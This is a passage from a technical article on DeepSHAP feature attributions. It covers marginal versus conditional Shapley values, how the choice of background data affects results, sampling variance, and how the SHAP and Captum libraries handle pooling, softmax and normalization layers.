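Two of the inputs in the marginal column, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, never occur in the data. They cause no problem for $f$, but they would for the model $g(x_1,x_2) = 11x_1 - 10x_2$. This model has the same output as $f$ on all real data, but it returns 11 at $(1,0)$ and $-10$ at $(0,1)$. Its marginal Shapley values are therefore $(5.5, -5)$, while its conditional ones are still $(0.25, 0.25)$.

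DeepSHAP runs the network only on the explained input and the baselines, which are usually all real examples, and never on such hybrids. Its attributions are still subject to the problem because the multipliers depend on the network's weights. For $g$ the multipliers are 11 and $-10$, and DeepSHAP returns exactly $(5.5, -5)$.

The independence assumption applies only between the known features and the absent ones. Each hybrid takes all its absent features from the same background example, which preserves their dependence on one another. Chen and colleagues describe an alternative that draws each absent feature separately, which also removes the dependence among the absent features.

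### Observing a value and setting it

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal values with a distinction from the theory of causality. Observing that the second sensor reads 1 is evidence about the first sensor. Setting the second input to 1 by hand is not, and it leaves the first input as it was. In the notation of Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, $do(X_S = x_S)$ means setting the features in $S$ to the values $x_S$. For the inputs of a model,

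$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

and the right-hand side is the marginal value function.

The equation holds regardless of the causal relations between the features in the real world, because the intervention changes only the model's inputs. Typing a different weight into a risk calculator, for example, changes the calculator's output without changing anyone's actual weight. The marginal version therefore gives zero attribution to a feature that the model ignores, while the conditional version may give it a nonzero one.

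On this view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP values with the conditional expectation and treat the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal expectation correct in its own right, and they object to later work that tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately.

*Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) proves that each change in the conditional value function splits into a direct effect, which passes through the model, and an indirect effect, which comes from what the new feature reveals about the others. In the sensor example, adding $x_2 = 1$ to the empty set raises the conditional value from 0.5 to 1. The model ignores $x_2$, so the direct effect is 0 and the whole increase is indirect.

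The causal argument establishes which expectation describes a change to the model's inputs, but someone who asks for an explanation may not want to know about such changes.

### The objection to unnatural inputs

Training constrains a network's output only where there are data. Elsewhere, as with $g$ at $(1,0)$, the output may be arbitrary, and marginal Shapley values use such outputs to explain ordinary predictions. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye and colleagues favour keeping the inputs realistic. The "manifold" is the region where real examples lie.

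One way to estimate conditional values is to train a generative model that fills in the absent features to fit the known ones. Another is to train a surrogate model on incomplete inputs, as KernelSHAP-S does. According to Chen and colleagues, the surrogate is easier to train, needs only one evaluation per subset, and has given more accurate estimates in practice. Either way, the explanation depends on a second trained model, whose quality is hard to check because every subset of features has a different conditional distribution.

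*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more broadly that the game-theoretic problem Shapley values solve does not match the purposes for which people use them as explanations. It advises against using them except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

Some critics also consider it a weakness that there are two competing versions. Chen and colleagues reply that correlated features cause the same problem for other explanation methods, and even for the coefficients of a linear regression. The models $f$ and $g$, for example, fit the data equally well with very different coefficients.

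### Explaining the model or the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) presents a choice between marginal Shapley values, which describe the function the model computes, and conditional values, which describe the information the features carry about its output. In its example, a model predicts mortality without using body mass index, but conditional values still give body mass index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use.

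That result would mislead someone looking for a bug in the model, but it could help someone looking for discrimination. A lender's model may not use an applicant's ethnicity and still rely on an address that reveals it. The marginal value for ethnicity is then zero, but conditional values can expose the connection.

The large marginal values of $g$ can be useful in the same way. If one of the two sensors breaks after the model is deployed, the input $(1,0)$ will occur and the output will jump from 1 to 11. A reader can see this risk from the marginal values $(5.5, -5)$ but not from the conditional values.

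The dispute also depends on how the model was trained. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* points out that regularization, which penalizes large weights during training, can spread a model's reliance over correlated features. In the sensor example, a linear model fits the data if its two coefficients sum to 1. A small penalty on the squared coefficients sets both to 0.5, and the two versions then agree.

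| Model | Marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) | Conditional Shapley values at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| $11x_1 - 10x_2$ | (5.5, −5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Another proposal, causal Shapley values, accounts for how the features influence one another in the real world. It requires a causal graph of the features, which is rarely available.

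DeepSHAP uses only the marginal version, because averaging over single baselines works only for that version. Users can still choose the background data, and their choice has large effects.

### A black image or a thousand photographs

The background can give two features different attributions even when they have the same value and the model uses them identically. Take $f = x_1 + x_2$, where each feature is 1 or 2, and explain the input $(2,2)$. If 90 percent of the background examples have $x_1 = 2$ but only 10 percent have $x_2 = 2$, the Shapley values are 0.1 and 0.9. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* presents this kind of result as a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable, because the second feature is further from its average and so contributes more to the output being above average.

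The effect is more extreme with a single baseline. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses a person's height, weight and gender, with a baseline of all zeros. If the data encode "male" as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0. If they encode it as 1, an equivalent model makes the same prediction for the same man, but his gender gets an attribution of $-10$.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee demonstrated the problem by using G-DeepSHAP on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs. The network classified 75.56 percent of test images correctly. They explained an image with many dark pixels, once with an all-black baseline and once with 1,000 random training images as the background. They measured each pixel's credit by summing the absolute attributions of its three colour channels. Dark pixels looked important to the researchers,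 but they received little credit with the black baseline and a large share with the 1,000 images. Integrated gradients and the sampling method IME showed the same pattern.

The first result follows from the formula, which gives no credit to a pixel that matches the baseline, whatever the network's weights.

Attributions computed with a black baseline correctly describe how the picture differs from a black one, although this baseline has been called biased. People rarely want to know that about a photograph, so the larger background is usually the better choice. But in a linear model, a pixel whose value equals the background mean gets zero credit, even with 1,000 baselines. In a nonlinear network, the contributions relative to darker and lighter baselines often have opposite signs, though they need not cancel exactly. A photograph's mid-grey regions may therefore receive too little credit,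 for the same kind of reason that dark regions do with a black baseline.

### Comparing an older man with other older men

A second experiment in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* uses a fully connected network trained on NHANES I, a US health survey, to predict whether a person would die within 15 years. The network's area under the ROC curve was 0.872, which means that in about 87 percent of pairs of one person who died and one who survived, it gave the person who died the higher risk.

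The attributions for the model's prediction about a 74-year-old man changed with the background data. With a background drawn from the whole survey, age and sex had large attributions because many of the baselines were younger or female. With a background of older men, the attribution to sex disappeared, the attribution to age shrank, and the attribution to physical activity became much larger.

Sex disappears from the explanation because every baseline is male, so $x_i - b_i = 0$ for that feature, however the model uses it. The choice of background therefore matters in an audit. A bank that explains its decisions about women only by comparing them with other women will always report that sex played no role.

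The change in physical activity's attribution depends on the model and the data, and the preprint and journal version explain it differently. The 2021 preprint attributes it to older people being less active than the general population, which makes an active man stand out more among them. The journal version suggests that activity may do more to extend healthy life at older ages. In DeepSHAP's terms, the first explanation concerns the distance $x_i - b_i$ and the second concerns the multiplier. Comparing these two factors across the two backgrounds would show which changed, but the paper doesn't make this comparison.

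### Choosing the background by clustering

To avoid picking such groups by hand, the authors propose k-means clustering. The user selects a few features, such as age and sex, and the algorithm divides the training data into $k$ clusters $C_1, \dots, C_k$ with means $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ so as to minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{\hat{x} \in C_j} \lVert \hat{x} - \mu_j \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{x}$ contains only the selected features of an example. The explained input belongs to the cluster with the nearest mean, and the members of that cluster become its background data. Because the distances combine different units, the selected features need comparable scales. If age is in years and sex is 0 or 1, a difference in sex counts no more than one year of age.

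The paper used eight clusters based on age and sex, one of which consisted of men aged 62 to 75. It recommends clustering on meaningful features that people can't change, such as age. An explanation that removes most of the effect of age puts more emphasis on features that a patient could act on.

In the removal test on older men, the background from this cluster did clearly better than the general one, both for features with positive attributions and for those with negative ones. Much of this advantage arises because age and sex rank highly under the general background, yet replacing an older man's age and sex with the average for older men barely changes the input.

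Clustering may also reduce the number of unnatural hybrids. For example, a man with a recorded pregnancy can't arise if all the baselines are men. But a hybrid within a cluster can still be implausible, for instance if it combines one man's height with another's weight. Clustering also doesn't turn marginal values into conditional ones, because it uses the same group of examples for every subset of features, whereas the conditional value function needs a different group for each.

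### How many background examples

Even when it is clear which population to compare with, a different random sample from it gives different attributions. A short calculation shows why this sampling error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of baselines. Let $D_b$ be DeepSHAP's attribution of one feature for baseline $b$, and let $\sigma^2$ be its variance over the population. For $K$ independent random baselines,

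$$\operatorname{Var}\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{b} D_b\Bigr) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{b} \operatorname{Var}(D_b) = \frac{K\sigma^2}{K^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{K}.$$

The first step uses independence, which makes the covariances between baselines zero. The typical sampling error is the square root of the variance, $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$. Using ten times as many baselines reduces the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third.

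If the $K$ background examples are drawn without replacement from a population of $N$, the variance is multiplied by $(N-K)/(N-1)$. This factor is zero when the background includes the whole population. With 1,000 examples out of 30,000, it reduces the variance by only about 3 percent.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, measured the variation using DeepExplainer, the SHAP library's implementation of DeepSHAP. Their data, from the MIMIC-III database, covered 44,918 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital, 3,958 of which ended in the patient's death. They trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units on 70 percent of the admissions and explained its predictions for the other 13,476. For each background size from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 random backgrounds and repeated the explanations with each one.

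The table gives the variance of the attributions over the 100 draws for some of the 21 variables. The last row and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Variable | 100 examples | 500 examples | 1,000 examples | Variance at 100 divided by variance at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 26.71 | 8.85 | 5.20 | 5.1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 271.31 | 44.27 | 24.13 | 11.2 |
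| Age | 153.31 | 22.16 | 11.21 | 13.7 |
| Platelet count | 325.33 | 49.46 | 23.21 | 14.0 |
| Sodium | 60.20 | 6.54 | 2.65 | 22.7 |
| Sum over all 21 variables | 1,657 | 256 | 130 | 12.8 |

The calculation above predicts a ratio of 10 in the last column. The ratio for the sum is close to that, and the sum halves almost exactly between 500 and 1,000 examples, as it should. The ratios for single variables differ more, from 5 to 23. A variance estimated from 100 draws is rough, especially if a few patients with extreme measurements produce very large attributions whenever they are in the sample.

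The size of these figures is harder to interpret, because the table's caption calls them means but the formula in the paper adds up the variances of all 13,476 patients. If they are sums, the attribution of age for a typical patient varied by about 0.11 with 100 background examples and 0.03 with 1,000. The network's output is a probability of death, and only 9 percent of the patients died, so a variation of 0.11 is large. The formula also uses absolute attributions, so a change from $+0.1$ to $-0.1$ counts as no change.

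Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by their total absolute attribution over all patients. This ranking can be unstable even though it combines thousands of explanations. All the explanations in one repetition share the same background, so their sampling errors are related and don't average out.

To compare two rankings, they split each into quarters and measured how well the quarters matched. The Jaccard index is the number of variables that appear in both versions of a quarter divided by the number that appear in either. It rose from 0.87 with 100 examples to 0.92 with 1,000, so the quarters had mostly the same members. A stricter score, adapted from the BLEU measure for machine translation, depends on which variables are directly next to each other. It rose from 0.43 to 0.64. This score is the fourth root of the share of matching pairs, which raises low values, so even one matching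 pair in a quarter gives at least 0.67. An average of 0.43 therefore means that at least a third of the quarters had no matching pair.

Both scores were lower for the two middle quarters, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important variables more reliably than the rest. For the Jaccard index, part of this pattern may arise because a variable can leave a middle quarter by moving up or down, but can leave the top or bottom quarter in only one direction.

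Yuan and colleagues recommend using the largest background the user has time to run, and estimating the run time from a trial with 100 examples, since it grows in proportion to the number of examples. They studied only one data set and one network, so another model may need quite a different number. They also measured only stability, not propagation error.

### Different explanations for the same loan

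Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, studied how much explanations vary from run to run, using a wider range of data and models. They tested KernelSHAP and Permutation SHAP, which samples permutations, but not DeepSHAP. They computed each explanation with 100 background examples and repeated it with five random seeds. The figures below are for KernelSHAP with random backgrounds, applied to the FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data.

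The set of three features with the largest attributions differed between two runs in 28 percent of comparisons for data on German loan applicants, 30 percent for diabetes data, 24 percent for US census income data, and 49 percent for Give Me Some Credit, a data set for predicting late payments. For Give Me Some Credit, the single most important feature differed in 43 percent of comparisons.

For example, the model gave one German applicant a 94 percent probability of being a bad credit risk. In one run, the main reasons were the amount of credit, existing loans and the length of the loan. In another run of the same model on the same application, they were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history.

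The attributions themselves had changed little. For almost every pair of runs, the distance between whole attribution vectors stayed within the threshold that Hwang and colleagues had set for a substantial difference. Rankings change easily when several features have similar attributions. The German applicant's savings had a median attribution of 0.055 and the checking account 0.050, so a small fluctuation was enough to reverse their order.

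KernelSHAP samples subsets of features as well as background examples, so not all of this variation would affect DeepSHAP. Hwang and colleagues could not fully separate the two sources of variation. The German data have 16 features and therefore 65,536 subsets, of which each run sampled at most 1,024. Give Me Some Credit has only 10 features and therefore 1,024 subsets, so a run can include all of them. KernelSHAP is then exact for a fixed background, so the variation between its runs should come from the background alone. DeepSHAP averages over the same kind of background sample and is likely to vary similarly.

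Increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 examples reduced the disagreement about the top three features on this data set from 49 to 19 percent. The typical sampling error should fall to a quarter of its original size, but the number of changed rankings need not fall by the same factor, because it depends on how many features are nearly tied.

K-means can also summarise the whole training set with 100 representative points, rather than supply one cluster as the background. Hwang and colleagues found that such summaries made the explanations much more stable but moved them away from those based on the full training data. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features under the summaries differed substantially from the full-data result in 89 percent of comparisons, compared with 6 percent for random samples of the same size. The summary replaces groups of real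 examples with points near their averages, which can cause the same kind of error as a single mean baseline.

DeepSHAP can use larger random background samples than KernelSHAP because it takes less computation per background example. With 100 background examples and 1,024 subsets, KernelSHAP needs about 100,000 network evaluations per explanation. Computing 9,000 such explanations took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one Nvidia L40S graphics card. With 1,600 background examples, DeepSHAP needs 1,601 forward passes and 1,600 backward passes per explanation.

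DeepSHAP also computes a separate attribution for every baseline, so a single run is enough to estimate the sampling error. The standard deviation of the attributions across $K$ baselines, divided by $\sqrt{K}$, estimates the sampling error of their average. In the running example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ at $(2,1)$, the first feature's attribution is $4/3$ for the baseline $(0,0)$ and 1 for $(1,1)$. With 100 random baselines from a population split evenly between these two points, the standard deviation is about $1/6$ and the sampling error about 0.017. To check whether sampling error could explain why one feature ranks above another, one can apply the same formula to the difference between their attributions for each baseline.

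## DeepSHAP in software libraries and applied research

Most people who run DeepSHAP use either DeepExplainer, from the SHAP library, or DeepLiftShap, from Captum. Both run the Rescale rule once per baseline and average the results. Neither seems to offer RevealCancel. Captum's *attribution algorithms* page lists it for a later release, and it is also missing from SHAP's *deep_tf.py*, an older copy of DeepExplainer's TensorFlow code, according to a note in that file. DeepExplainer also works with PyTorch, although the SHAP project still describes this support as "preliminary" on the package site PyPI.

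The user supplies a trained network, the background data and the inputs to explain. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen background examples. The documentation also describes the output as an approximation based on conditional expectations, although DeepSHAP estimates marginal Shapley values.

Both programs put explained inputs and baselines into the same batch to compare each activation with its reference activation. With 100 baselines, the older DeepExplainer code makes 100 copies of the explained input and sends 200 rows through the network, although the explained input needs only one forward pass. Captum pairs all inputs with all baselines at once, so 10 images and 100 baselines make a batch of 2,000 rows. On a large network, this can exhaust the graphics card's memory unless the user explains fewer images at a time.

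### Rules for pooling, products and softmax

The two programs differ from the published method mainly in how they treat operations with several inputs. The table lists the rules in Captum's code as of June 2026. The last column shows whether each rule gives exact Shapley values for the operation on its own, with a single baseline.

| Operation | Captum's rule | Exact for this operation alone? |
|---|---|---|
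| ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, GELU | Rescale | Yes |
| Product or quotient of two varying inputs | Average over the two orders of switching them | Yes |
| Product of two varying matrices | Multiply by the average of the other matrix's two values | Yes |
| Larger of two varying inputs | Average over the two orders | Yes |
| Max pooling | The whole change goes to one input | No |
| Softmax | Depends on how the network's code calls it | No |
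| Batch normalization outside training | Ordinary gradient | Yes, because it is linear |
| Built-in layer normalization | Ordinary gradient | No |

For max pooling, Captum gives the whole of any rise in the maximum between the baseline run and the explained run to the input that is largest in the explained run, and the whole of any fall to the input that was largest in the baseline run. Lundberg and Lee proposed a different rule. In the example of the three men who answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, Captum's rule gives the top scorer all five dollars, while the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. The older SHAP code uses the same rule as Captum, although the project's description on PyPI lists the maximum among the components it handles with Shapley equations.

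The pooling rule's attributions always sum to the change in the maximum, but they can be far from the Shapley values when a different input becomes the largest. Suppose one input falls from 9 to 0 while another rises from 0 to 10. The maximum rises from 9 to 10, and the pooling rule gives the first input 0 and the second 1. The Shapley values are $-4.5$ and $5.5$, because if the first input changes before the second, the maximum drops to 0 before rising to 10.

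Captum does use the exact rule when the code calls the function for the elementwise maximum of two tensors. If two inputs rise from $(0,0)$ to $(3,2)$, Captum assigns them attributions of $(2,1)$ with that function but $(3,0)$ with max pooling, so the explanation depends on how the programmer wrote the same operation.

Products, such as those in the gates of an LSTM, are less of a problem because the rule for a single product is exact. But Captum can't access the sigmoid and tanh functions inside PyTorch's built-in recurrent layers, so its documentation advises users to build their own versions.

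### What happens to a layer without a rule

*PyTorch Deep Explainer* (gabrieltseng, 2018) added PyTorch support to the SHAP library, but its code attached its rules only to modules, the layer objects that a network stores. PyTorch networks can also apply operations such as ReLU and max pooling as plain function calls. Networks that did so didn't work with the code, even if they computed the same output as networks that used modules. Lundberg accepted the code but expected this limitation to cause trouble.

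Captum used to depend on modules as well, but its current code also intercepts many common function calls. Functions not on its list keep their ordinary gradients, and Captum gives no warning. The list includes GELU but not SiLU, an activation function that many recent language models use.

SHAP's *Release notes* show that DeepExplainer has gained support for new layers one at a time. It added PyTorch's SELU activation in May 2024, its Identity layer in June 2025 and its Flatten layer in October 2025. Identity returns its input unchanged and Flatten only rearranges it, so neither needs new mathematics. TensorFlow support has had similar gaps. According to a proposed fix on GitHub, TensorFlow 2 had introduced operations that were still missing from DeepExplainer's table.

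In evaluation mode, batch normalization uses a fixed mean and variance, so it is linear and its ordinary gradient is the correct multiplier. Layer normalization is nonlinear because it subtracts the mean of the current activations and divides by their standard deviation, so using its ordinary gradient as the multiplier can make the attributions wrong.

In a layer with only two units, layer normalization turns the activations into $(1,-1)$ if the first is larger and $(-1,1)$ if the second is, ignoring the effect of a tiny constant in the divisor. If the activations change from $(1,0)$ in the baseline run to $(0,1)$ in the explained run, the first output falls by 2. Its gradient is practically zero at both points, so both units get an attribution of 0 and their total is off by 2.

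Users can write the same normalization as squares, a reciprocal square root and a product, all of which have rules in Captum. Each unit then gets $-1$, which is exact in this case. So users can sometimes repair an explanation by rewriting a layer, without retraining the network.

Captum stores the activations of each supported module on the module itself. If a network uses one ReLU module in two places, the second use overwrites the activations from the first. Captum then stops with an error message containing an instruction to use each module only once. Creating a separate ReLU module for each place fixes the error without changing the network's output, because a ReLU has no weights.

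### The check on the total

Because DeepSHAP's attributions should satisfy efficiency, software can detect many unsupported layers by adding up the attributions. For the explained input $x$ and background data $B$, the discrepancy is

$$\delta = \sum_i \hat\phi_i - \Bigl(f(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f(b)\Bigr),$$

where $\hat\phi_i$ is DeepSHAP's attribution for feature $i$. Apart from rounding, it should be zero.

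SHAP runs this check by default. In the older TensorFlow code, DeepExplainer stops with an error if any discrepancy reaches 0.01, whatever the scale of the output. For a network that predicts house prices in dollars, rounding error alone may exceed this limit. But the limit is lenient for a network that predicts rare events. If a patient's predicted risk is 0.008 and the background average is 0.002, attributions of zero for every feature would pass.

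Captum calculates the discrepancy only on request and leaves the user to judge it. It returns a separate value for each pair of input and baseline, which makes its check more sensitive than one based on an average over the background, where a discrepancy of $+0.5$ for one baseline and $-0.5$ for another would cancel.

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for a library that analyses DNA models, shows the check at work on a trained network. The network, called BPNet, reads 2,114 letters of DNA and predicts where and how often the protein GATA2 binds. The tutorial inserts a GATA2 binding motif into a random sequence and uses 20 shuffled copies of the result as baselines. For the predicted number of binding events, tangermeme and Captum gave identical attributions, and the discrepancies were around $10^{-7}$.

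The network's other output is a profile of binding along the sequence. To explain it, the tutorial multiplies each position's score by its softmax probability and adds the products into one number. The program had no rule for this custom step, and the discrepancies rose to between 0.66 and 1.40. They fell back to about $10^{-7}$ once the user registered the multiplication as a nonlinear operation.

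Registering the step corrects the total but doesn't give the step's Shapley values. The rule divides the change in each product by the change in the score at the same position, which assigns all the credit to that score. But softmax makes each probability depend on the scores at all positions, so a change in one score can alter the product at another position without getting any credit for it.

The check can also fail when the attributions are fine. For DNA, researchers often adjust the attributions afterwards, because a position that holds one letter can't hold another. When tangermeme's tutorial passed this adjustment to Captum, Captum reported discrepancies of 2.3 to 3.8 in absolute value, although its attributions matched tangermeme's. Captum calculated the discrepancies after the adjustment, when the total no longer needs to match.

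Softmax provides a stark example of wrong attributions that pass the check. Suppose that a classifier's scores for two classes are $(0,0)$ in the baseline run and $(2, 0.1)$ in the explained run. The probability of the first class rises from 0.5 to 0.87, almost entirely because of the first score. Following the code's arithmetic gives these attributions to the two scores:

| Calculation | First score | Second score | Sum |
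|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.39 | −0.02 | 0.37 |
| Captum, softmax as a module | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Captum, softmax as a function call | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The last row comes from a step that prevents numerical overflow. Before taking exponentials, the code subtracts the largest score from all scores, which doesn't change the probabilities. The shifted scores are $(0,0)$ in the baseline run and $(0,-1.9)$ in the explained run. Only the second shifted score differs between the runs, so the second class's score gets all the credit, although it barely changed before the shift. The older SHAP code handles the shift the same way. Explaining the scores before the softmax, as Shrikumar and colleagues recommended for other reasons, avoids the problem at the output layer.

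A large discrepancy is therefore a good reason to look for an unsupported operation, but a small one shows only that each step passed on the right total, as even the division in the last row does.

### Transformers and attention

Transformers also use softmax inside their attention layers, so avoiding it at the output layer doesn't remove it from the network. For each token (a word or part of a word), an attention layer computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It multiplies queries by keys to get a score for each pair of tokens, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to average the values.

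Captum has rules for matrix products and the softmax, so it can process an attention layer written as separate steps. But PyTorch also provides a single function for the whole attention calculation. Captum has no rule for this function or for built-in layer normalization, so it uses their ordinary gradients. The way a transformer is coded can therefore affect whether its attributions add up to the right total.

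SHAP's release notes from December 2023 to May 2026 list no added support for attention or layer normalization in DeepExplainer. The notes for 0.53.0rc0, a later test version published in 2026, mention DeepExplainer only in connection with removing outdated warnings about TensorFlow versions.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identified attention heads and layer normalization as the main reasons gradient-based explanations were unreliable. These layers may cause similar problems in DeepSHAP if it has no rule for them, because it then uses their ordinary gradients.

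*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, 2025) examines a version of layer-wise relevance propagation designed for attention layers and proves that its rules for products can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. In the paper's experiments, passing no relevance back through the softmax brought the explanations closer to the effect of leaving out one part of the input at a time, especially in the middle and later layers.

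DeepSHAP's product rule is exact for any single product, but its attributions for a chain of products can depend on the order of multiplication. Take $x_1x_2x_3$ with a baseline of zeros and the explained input $(1,1,1)$. If the network computes $x_1x_2$ and then multiplies by $x_3$, the rule assigns half the credit to $x_3$ and half to $x_1x_2$, which gives $(0.25, 0.25, 0.5)$. If the network starts with $x_2x_3$, the result is $(0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$. The exact Shapley values are $1/3$ each. An attention layer contains a similar chain, because it multiplies queries by keys and then uses the results to weight the values.

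None of this measures DeepSHAP's error on a trained transformer. Anyone who needs accurate attributions can check some of them against long KernelSHAP runs that use the same background data.

### What agreement with known science can show

Applied researchers seldom compare DeepSHAP's attributions with those from a sampling method. They often check instead whether the attributions agree with existing knowledge. An early example is the 2022 gene-expression study by Chen, Lundberg and Lee, who found published research linking several top-ranked genes to related diseases.

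The strength of this evidence depends on how many such links would appear by chance. Suppose that 5 percent of all genes have a published link to a disease. A random list of 20 genes then has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one of them, but only about an 8 percent chance of containing three or more. For a heavily studied disease, the share of linked genes may be much higher, which makes a match less surprising. A fair test therefore compares the number of linked genes in the whole list with the number in random lists.

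Pathway attributions need a further correction for pathway size, because each is the sum of the attributions of the pathway's genes. If the genes' attributions were independent noise around zero, the typical magnitude of this sum would grow with the square root of the number of genes. A pathway of 200 genes would then typically have a total about three times as large as one of 20, even if it were no more relevant to the disease.

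A match between the attributions and known science is weak evidence that the attributions are accurate, even if it is unlikely to be chance, because it tests the model and the explanation method together. A gene with a very strong effect will rank near the top even if its attribution is off by a third. If the attributions contradict known science, either the method or the model may be wrong. The method may also have correctly shown that the model relies on a shortcut, such as a difference between laboratories.

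Selective reporting weakens the evidence further. A researcher can choose the output to explain, the background data, the number of top features to discuss and the explanation method. If each of five independent combinations of these choices had a 30 percent chance of producing a plausible story by luck, at least one would do so 83 percent of the time. A reader who sees only the successful combination can't tell how many others the researcher tried.

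Suppose accurate attributions would lead to a plausible published result 90 percent of the time, and inaccurate ones 60 percent of the time. A plausible result would multiply the odds that the attributions are accurate by $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$, raising a probability of 50 percent to 60 percent. If researchers keep trying until something looks plausible, a plausible result becomes nearly certain whether or not the attributions are accurate, so it provides almost no evidence of their accuracy.

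When DeepSHAP and another explanation method agree about the same network, their result is more likely to reflect the network than an error in DeepSHAP. The other method should not share DeepSHAP's likely errors, so KernelSHAP is a better choice than integrated gradients.

Exact Shapley values can also be computed on the DNA models that researchers use, if the baseline differs from the input at only a few positions. tangermeme's tutorial inserts the seven-letter motif AGATAAG into a random sequence and creates baselines by shuffling the whole sequence, so most of the 2,114 positions may differ. If the baseline instead changed only the seven letters of the motif, every other position would have a Shapley value of exactly zero. With each position as one feature, the remaining seven have only $2^7 = 128$ subsets, so an exact calculation would take 128 network evaluations per baseline. Comparing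 the results with DeepSHAP's attributions would directly measure the propagation error for that motif.
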